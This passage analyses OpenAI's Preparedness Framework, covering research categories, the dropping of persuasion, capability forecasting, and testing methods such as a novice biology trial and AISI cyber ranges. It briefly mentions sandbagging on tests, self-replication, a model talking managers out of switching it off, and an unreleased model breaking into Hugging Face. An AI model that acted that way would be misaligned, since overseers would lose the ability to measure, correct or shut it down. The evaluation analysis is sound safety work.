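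Some entries on the research list may never move to the main list. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, harms nobody in itself, so OpenAI can at most correct for it when testing other abilities. Replication, by contrast, appeared in the Beta as part of a category called "model autonomy". OpenAI rated a model critical in that category if it could profitably survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human instruction. In version 2, OpenAI split the category. It kept self-improvement on the main list and moved replication and long-range autonomy to the research list because their threat models were not mature enough. A model therefore no longer crosses a threshold just because it can copy itself.

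### The search for unknown risks

In the Beta, OpenAI wrote that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Its first response was to choose categories that would act as "tripwires". It looked for the smallest set of abilities such that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would require at least one of them. To shut down a power grid, for instance, a model would have to hack the control system or persuade an engineer to help. A developer that watches for hacking and persuasion may therefore catch this danger even if it never considered power grids.

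The second was a standing search for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. When the Preparedness team argued for a new category, it also had to present the evidence against adding it. OpenAI gave unknown unknowns a row in its sample scorecard, with a placeholder grade of low. It is hard to see what a real grade could have meant, since nobody can test a model for a danger they haven't thought of. But the row would have reminded whoever filled in the scorecard that the other four categories might not be enough.

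The Preparedness Challenge, the public contest that OpenAI launched in October 2023, was part of this search. OpenAI graded the hundreds of entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage, and the best entries also showed what an attacker would gain over tools without AI. It chose ten winners and named nine. Besides the financial crisis, the medicine doses and the flight paths, their subjects included:

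- finding targets for blackmail and scams
- working out classified or sensitive information
- stopping people from getting medical care
- running ransomware attacks, which break victims' computers and demand payment to restore them.

Several of these are new uses for abilities that OpenAI was already tracking, such as hacking for ransomware and persuasion for blackmail, so the contest gives some support to the idea of tripwires. It also shows how much OpenAI's later criteria narrowed the search. A financial crisis could plausibly cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but an ordinary blackmail scheme would fall far short of severe harm.

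Roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, describing online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because many entrants may have been developing an idea they had just read. OpenAI's announcement of the contest put "individualized persuasion" first in its list of risks.

### Persuasion, removed and partly restored

Changing somebody's mind usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation or a well-made podcast. OpenAI originally worried about persuasion because a model could produce material up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort. Its Preparedness Framework (Beta) therefore graded models by the level of human persuader they could match.

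On the Beta's persuasion scale, a low-risk model was as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium-risk model matched a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A high-risk model had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", enough to affect elections dramatically. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In one of the Beta's two worked examples, a newly trained model tests high for persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release until mitigations lower the grade to medium, and tightens its security because foreign disinformation groups would now want to steal the model.

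Persuasion was still in the framework in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris. The company removed it two months later, giving three reasons. It already had rules against political manipulation and investigated misuse. Many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from, and OpenAI was supporting state laws on this in Florida and California. Persuasion also did not meet the criteria for inclusion.

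OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. Mowshowitz concludes that it must have been the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he says Meta proposed first. He accepts the purpose of this rule, because a developer can deal with some harms after they start. But he thinks the rule fails for persuasion, because a model may persuade people not to undo the harm. For example, a model might convince a company's managers that it is harmless. The harm would look easy to remedy because they could switch the model off at any time, but they would no longer see a reason to do so.

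*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provided better evidence on how persuasive models are. It reported four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Ordinary people shifted it by 4.7 points, the best performers from a large persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and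 competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, at about 50 words per message. Without those limits, it had written nearly 300 words almost instantly. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from supplying a lot of information quickly, which any chatbot can do.

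The other two experiments compared AI with professional canvassers. In one, people could donate real money to Save the Children, and AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

On the Beta's scale, these systems have passed medium, because they are clearly more persuasive than ordinary people in conversation. They are still far from critical. Among people who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, so the AI failed to win over about half of them. Whether the systems have reached high is harder to judge, because a 13-point shift in opinion measured right after a chat may not last until an election, and the experiments covered only text.

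The findings weaken some possible reasons for leaving persuasion out. Researchers can evidently measure it, and a persuader that beats experts at almost no cost is new. But the findings don't show how changed opinions would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so OpenAI can reasonably keep persuasion off its main list. Putting it on the research list would still be better than leaving it off both, because OpenAI created that list for dangers that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the main list's criteria.

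By then persuasion had partly returned under another name. In the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI lists four risks:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference
- loss of control.

OpenAI's second and third tiers for cyber offence closely follow High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, as do its tiers for biology and chemistry. OpenAI names nuclear and radiological weapons as a risk but sets no tiers for them or for manipulation. It does not yet estimate the severity and probability of harm from manipulation, as it does for the other three risks. Manipulation is therefore listed as a risk again, but no result in a persuasion test would require OpenAI to delay a model.

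### Harms that nobody can name or measure yet

Mowshowitz's objection about persuasion is part of a broader one, that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". A danger nobody has imagined can't meet the first criterion, because there is no chain of causes to describe, or the second, because there is nothing to test. Version 2 also has no equivalent of the Beta's row for unknown unknowns. OpenAI now reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something important, but Mowshowitz thinks adding a danger once it is known is completely different from treating the unknown as a threat from the start. He thinks defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially with models that act autonomously.

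OpenAI argues that the criteria direct effort to the dangers that most need advance preparation. A team that must build tests and safeguards for every conceivable harm will build few of them well. For less well understood dangers, OpenAI points to its Research Categories, which it says let it "remain at the forefront of understanding emerging capabilities".

Research Categories work well for dangers that people can name but can't yet measure. The framework includes sandbagging and replication, and OpenAI has committed to studying them. The categories do little for dangers that no one has named, because each category covers a named danger. Listing a danger as a Research Category can also understate how close it is. OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no person directs. Little more than a year after OpenAI put autonomy on the list, one of its unreleased models broke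 into Hugging Face.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in November 2026 that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Perplexity falls as models get better at predicting text. OpenAI saw transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge once the logarithm of perplexity on its internal test fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

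The perplexity limits he proposes do not depend on naming the harm. Developers would not go beyond them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Such a limit could stop a model whose dangers nobody had foreseen. But developers could not use it to decide which safeguards to build, because a filter for biology questions or a check on customers' identities only makes sense once somebody has described the attack it is meant to prevent.

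## How can a developer assess models it has not built yet?

A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist, so it has to estimate the model's abilities from other evidence. It can extend the trend in earlier models' test scores, test unfinished versions during training, set warning levels below the real threshold, and ask experts what they expect.

The estimate has to cover several future models because safeguards can take longer to build than models do. Suppose a developer finishes a more capable model every four months and needs 12 months to secure its weights against a foreign intelligence service. If the third model from now is the first one worth stealing, and the developer forecasts only one model ahead, it will see the danger in month 8, with four months left to do 12 months of work.

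In the summer of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. By 18 August it had defined stricter security requirements, but it was still holding back many Astra training and testing jobs until staff could move them to more secure systems. The company wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of this engineering did not require having Astra, so starting earlier could have reduced the delay.

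### Extrapolating from earlier models

The simplest way to forecast a future model's test scores is to plot earlier models' scores against their release dates and extend the line. Anyone can do this, because release dates and many scores are public. But the trend will continue only if companies keep spending and innovating at the same rate. A developer planning a particular model can instead plot scores against the computing power used to train each earlier model, since it knows roughly how much the next one will get.

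Raw computing power is a poor guide to a model's capabilities when training methods improve. Developers therefore use effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a model trained with it on the same chips for the same time has twice the effective compute of its predecessor. If the developer also uses three times as many chips, effective compute rises sixfold.

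To make the adjustment, a developer estimates how much computation the old method would have needed to match the new result. The estimate will vary by subject if the new method helps a lot with mathematics and hardly at all with biology. OpenAI used the term "effective compute" in its Preparedness Framework (Beta) without defining it. One of the Beta's tests for a Critical model was whether it could, by itself, find and confirm a twofold improvement in compute efficiency, which would double effective compute without additional chips.

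Even with a good measure of compute, test scores may seem to jump when the underlying ability is rising steadily. Consider a task with 20 steps, where one mistake ruins the result:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

Scoring each step of a task reveals gradual improvement that would look like a sudden leap if testers counted only finished tasks. Researchers have traced some apparently sudden gains to counting only finished tasks, and others to tests with too few questions. They have also found that an average over many tasks is easier to predict than the score on any one of them. This is a problem for preparedness because a developer often needs to predict one particular skill, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment.

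### Warning levels and testing intervals

During training, a developer can save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and test it. A checkpoint gives better evidence than a trend line because it is an early version of the model itself. But it leaves less time to prepare, since training may have only weeks left.

A developer can get advance notice of a dangerous model by setting a warning level below the real threshold. Google DeepMind calls this an alert threshold and uses it to flag models that are approaching a dangerous level of ability. The gap between the two levels has to be larger than the progress a model can make between tests. If the developer tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a model that just misses the warning level at one test could have nearly four times as much effective compute by the next. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a fourfold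 interval and a sixfold buffer, which left some margin for error.

In version 2, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. A model that exceeds one may already have reached the real threshold, so the result is a reason to look more closely at the current model and doesn't necessarily give early warning about the next one.

The companies' rules on when to test have changed considerably.

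| Framework | When the developer tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | As often as needed, including after any more-than-twofold rise in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before each covered release, and at a checkpoint during development if forecasts and threat models justify it |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training |
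| Anthropic, May 2025 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise, measured on tests relevant to the risks, or after six months of further training and other elicitation work |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aim of testing after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regularly, with extra tests for a model that is far ahead of earlier ones |

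If a training programme raised effective compute 16-fold, OpenAI's original rule would have required about four rounds of tests, Anthropic's two and Google DeepMind's one. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's testing interval "great" in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and contrasted it with Anthropic's.

The later rules depend less on fixed amounts of compute, and OpenAI gives a good reason for this in version 2: advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A model might therefore gain a dangerous skill well before its effective compute had doubled. But a promise to test "regularly" is harder for outsiders to check than a rule to test after a twofold rise, which they can verify if the company publishes the figures.

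Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a full assessment included an informal forecast of whether the model would cross a threshold before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it treated the model as if it had crossed it. It did this with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. This precaution reduces the harm from a bad forecast, but only if the stronger safeguards are ready in time, so the developer still has to forecast when to start building them.

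### What remains of OpenAI's forecasting plans

In addition to a "preparedness roadmap" and monthly reports, OpenAI's Beta included duties that a forecast could trigger. If the company expected a model to reach High, it had to tighten security by the time the model reached that level.

In one scenario, a better prompting technique leads the team to forecast Critical cyber risk within six months. Once the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast, training stops, and the team then tests the model every month, both with and without the mitigations. Outside auditors must confirm the results before OpenAI does any development that would take the model to the Critical level. OpenAI made this requirement conditional on finding "qualified and effective auditors".

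Version 2 contains neither the twofold testing rule nor the roadmap, and the monthly report has gone too. In the change log, OpenAI lists twelve key changes, among them a decision to give safety drills lower priority, but does not mention dropping any of these three. Forecasts still matter in four places:

- OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release.
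- It starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold.
- It requires extra safeguards during development for a model that it forecasts will reach Critical.
- The Safety Advisory Group can recommend longer-term changes or investments that upcoming models are likely to need.

The last of these is closest to the roadmap, but it lets the group make recommendations without requiring anyone to forecast regularly. OpenAI may well still make regular forecasts internally. The published text commits it to acting on forecasts but no longer specifies how often it will make them.

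In the real case of Astra, OpenAI based its public warning in August 2026 on preliminary evaluations of the model itself, whereas the team in the scenario projected the danger from scaling estimates. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical only 25 days after first finding that it might be. That is much less than the six months in the scenario, and far too little time to design and build a new security system.

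### Calculating the lead time

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, a developer can calculate when a model will reach a threshold:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

The term log2 gives the number of doublings needed. For example, going from 4 to 32 takes three doublings (8, 16, 32).

One measure of a model's ability, used by METR, is the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and a model's level is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a developer decides that a model able to do 32-hour hacking tasks would be dangerous, and that the necessary safeguards take 12 months to build. If task length doubles every four months, it will double three times in those 12 months. The developer must therefore start building the safeguards when its models can do 4-hour tasks, even though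 they don't look dangerous yet.

Now suppose the developer starts at 4 hours but the doubling time turns out to be three months. Its models reach the threshold after nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. The table gives the results for other doubling times.

| Doubling time | When a 12-month project must start | Time from 4-hour to 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | At 8-hour tasks | 18 months |
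| 4 months | At 4-hour tasks | 12 months |
| 3 months | At 2-hour tasks | 9 months |
| 2 months | At 30-minute tasks | 6 months |

Mistakes in measuring a model's current capability also affect the forecast. If weak elicitation makes a model look half as capable as it is, the forecast date will be one doubling time too late. With a four-month doubling time, a better prompt could immediately bring that date forward by four months, which is roughly what happens in OpenAI's scenario. Setting the threshold at twice the dangerous level also makes the forecast one doubling time too late.

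The threshold is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. OpenAI does not define High or Critical in hours, so a developer has to judge what length of task corresponds to, say, automated attacks on well-defended networks. Longer tasks are also not always more dangerous, since a model could find a serious flaw in an hour but fail at a week of routine programming.

When the doubling time is uncertain, planning for the faster end of the range makes sense. A developer that thinks doubling takes between three and six months might, to be safe, start building safeguards when models can do 2-hour tasks. If doubling actually takes six months, the models need 24 months to reach 32-hour tasks, and the safeguards are ready a year early. Paying for a year of unneeded security is usually a much smaller loss than having a dangerous model and no protection. Restricting users a year too early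 is different, because refusing legitimate biology questions harms researchers immediately. A developer can avoid much of that harm by building the filters early and switching them on only when test results show they are needed.

A company that has started preparing too late can also delay the model. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was pausing internal training or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In the three-month example, a three-month pause would close the gap, but a competitor could still reach the threshold on the original date.

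### How forecasts have fared

OpenAI's short-range forecasts in biology were good. In April 2025, the company predicted that its models would soon be able to pose severe risks. In June, it warned in its post on preparing for future AI capabilities in biology that it expected coming models to reach High. A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. However, a month's notice is useful mainly to people who have already started preparing.

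Experts did worse over longer periods. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030. Tests then indicated that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done it.

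The experts therefore judged the ability dangerous but expected it at least five years later than it arrived. A company that scheduled its safeguards by their dates would have been badly unprepared. Their risk estimates may also be wrong, but the survey can't show whether they are, because nobody can count epidemics that AI has made more likely but that haven't happened.

An earlier tournament, run by the same institute in 2022, had a similar result. Participants estimated the probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave an average of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. One such surprise could be bad luck, but both forecasts underestimated AI progress.

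Researchers have also tried to predict agents' abilities statistically. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2025) compared six methods by testing them on past results from 38 language models. Some methods predicted a test score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and used that to predict the score. Using a method of the second kind, the researchers forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and simpler agents would solve 54%.

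This forecast for the best agents seems to have been slightly too high. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest at the time. The researchers had worried that the forecast would be too low, because their method did not account for recent gains from letting models think for longer. A six-point miss is small, but the test is fairly easy to forecast because it has a maximum score and many models had already taken it.

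Trends in cybersecurity have been harder to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend as well. A developer that needed 12 months to build safeguards for models capable of 32-hour tasks would have started, under the first estimate, when models could complete tasks of about 11 hours. At the revised rate, models would have reached 32 hours in about seven months, five months before the safeguards were ready.

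This record suggests that a developer should treat a trend line as a rough guide to the next few months and keep correcting it. Most of the misses here came from forecasting progress that was too slow, so it would be reasonable to allow for faster progress than the trend predicts. But these are only a handful of forecasts, and people tend to remember dramatic surprises. Developers can also be too cautious, as OpenAI now believes it was with GPT-2, given how weak the model was.

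### Forecasting with perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) bases its proposed limits on perplexity, which might also make forecasts more reliable. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score 0. Log-perplexity is the same as cross-entropy loss, which developers already track during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

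*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists the main figures, which OpenAI measured on unseen data from its internal codebase. The last column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
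| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.7 | about 50% |

The differences in perplexity look small beside the change in what the models can do. To make a forecast based on perplexity, a developer predicts how far it will fall, then what a model at that level will be able to do. Developers can track perplexity throughout training, but the second prediction is the difficult one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki has conceded much the same.

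Lower perplexity does not always mean a more accurate model either, because perplexity also rewards confidence, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it always picks correctly, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.10.

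PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Companies use different training data and test sets, and split text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz thinks the scores would still be useful for following one company's models over time, which is what a developer needs to calculate its own lead time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen data to test on.

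### Gains from new methods

Perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Anyone forecasting dangerous abilities from perplexity alone would have expected little change in those years, but OpenAI went from worrying about future biological risks to treating a released product as High.

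The flat stretch then ended with what Mowshowitz describes as a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Either kind of progress can therefore speed up while the other stalls, so a developer needs to track both.

New methods are hardest to forecast when they work on existing models. A new prompting technique can raise the ability of every model a company has already released, with no training run to serve as a warning. The Beta's rule of retesting after a major algorithmic breakthrough was useful because it would have caught gains that don't show up in a measure of compute. A developer can prepare by holding some safeguards in reserve and retesting old models when a better technique appears. In version 2, OpenAI promises to monitor advances in elicitation and reassess its evaluations as needed.

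AI may also change the rate of progress. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. Pachocki is more cautious about the present, attributing the current acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, according to kv.by's Russian-language news report *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ*. But he says the latest models already contribute to new designs and training methods, and could speed up fundamental research in machine learning in 2027.

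If Christiano is right, a constant doubling time is the wrong assumption. Suppose task length first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The three doublings from 4-hour to 32-hour tasks would take 4, 3.2 and about 2.6 months, or just under ten months in total. A developer that measured the first doubling correctly but assumed the next two would also take four months each would plan for 12 months and finish its safeguards more than two months late.

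## How are dangerous capabilities tested before release?

Once a model is even partly built, its developer can test it directly instead of extrapolating from earlier models. The results still need interpreting, because testers want to know what determined attackers could do with the model over months or years, but have much less time and far fewer attempts themselves.

### OpenAI's procedure

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to measure everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model it plans to release. Testers use the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which OpenAI may have to build for the tests. They also give it the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model run programs, keep notes and work through a long task.

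Refusals can make test scores understate what a model is able to do. If a model declines 90 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and answers the other 10 correctly, it scores 10%, even if it could have answered all of them.

How thoroughly testers probe a model depends on the access attackers are expected to have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, for example, its testers should also try training the model further.

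OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. They measure proxies, such as skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, because nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon. Each test has a preset indicative threshold, and OpenAI wants few false alarms and few misses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. A low threshold usually makes sense because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a miss could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

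Staff compile the automated results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive, such as a laboratory study, to check whether the automated scores reflect what the model can do. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may take no further action. A score above its indicative threshold isn't decisive, because the group uses "holistic judgment" and considers how sound the tests were. This discretion is reasonable for tests that measure proxies, but it also lets a company explain away an inconvenient score.

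### Why a result is a lower bound

OpenAI treats one round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, partly because scaffolds keep improving after testing. Test results also depend on computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally limits how many tokens a model can use in a test, and has found that raising such limits changes which tasks models can solve and how fast the field seems to be moving. An attacker with more money than the testers may therefore get more out of the same model.

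Attackers can also try again, so even an unreliable model can be useful to them. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. This matters most when a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker. An intruder whose first failure alerts the victim's security staff may not be able to keep trying.

A test result sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but it may still overstate the danger in the real world. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a flaw in part of a common web browser and wrote a working exploit for it. The testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so the exploit alone would not have taken over a browser with ordinary settings.

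### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, so the most direct test is to give novices a model and see how far they get in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

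Between June and August 2025 the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, let them choose their materials and allowed unlimited attempts. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

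The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference of about one person could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI rate to the internet-only rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true internet-only rate is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could be from under 2% to about 17%.

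The trial was inconclusive because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Several other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

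The modest benefit is surprising given how well the models do on written tests. The participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had apparently matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting questions. But experts write those questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

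OpenAI's method of elicitation uses expert testers with the best tools, so it measures what a skilled user can get out of a model, but the High threshold is about people without those skills. The method is still sensible as a precaution, since one skilled person could build a tool that thousands of novices then use. But because of this mismatch, a high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model would help someone in a laboratory.

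The trial isn't good evidence that current models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. On the other hand, it left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The researchers caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

Trials like this are also slow. The last session took place in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long, so these trials are more useful for checking whether the quick automated tests predict anything.

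### The 32-step network attack

Cyber tests are faster because the whole experiment runs on computers. AISI has long used short exercises that test one hacking skill at a time, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in succession. It therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Going from first examining the network to controlling all of it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

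*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts the following month. It also finished 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2 out of 10 on The Last Ones.

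Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about each model's true success rate. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for that rate, calculated with the exact binomial method.

| Model | Attempts finished | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

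The newer checkpoint finished twice as often as the April version. But with nine successes between them, two equally good versions would differ this much by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

A score of zero also does not show that a model is unable to do a task. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. A tester who sees ten failures in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 26%. A rate just below that would still mean about one success in every four attempts. To lower the limit to 1%, the tester would need to see 299 failures in a row.

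Recording how many steps the model completes helps, because a model that always gets stuck at step 31 is much closer to success than one that gets stuck at step 2. But more attempts at the same range can't show how the model would do against a different network. The intervals in the table cover only chance variation between attempts at the same exercise.

The Last Ones was also easier to attack than many real targets. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

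### Tests that become too easy

In its April post, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models from one another. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

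On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its true success rate on the simulation above 78%, with 95% confidence. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

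A test that a model always passes can't show how much more the model could do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look the same on success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities.

The range still had important weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including the lack of security staff to respond to the attack and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

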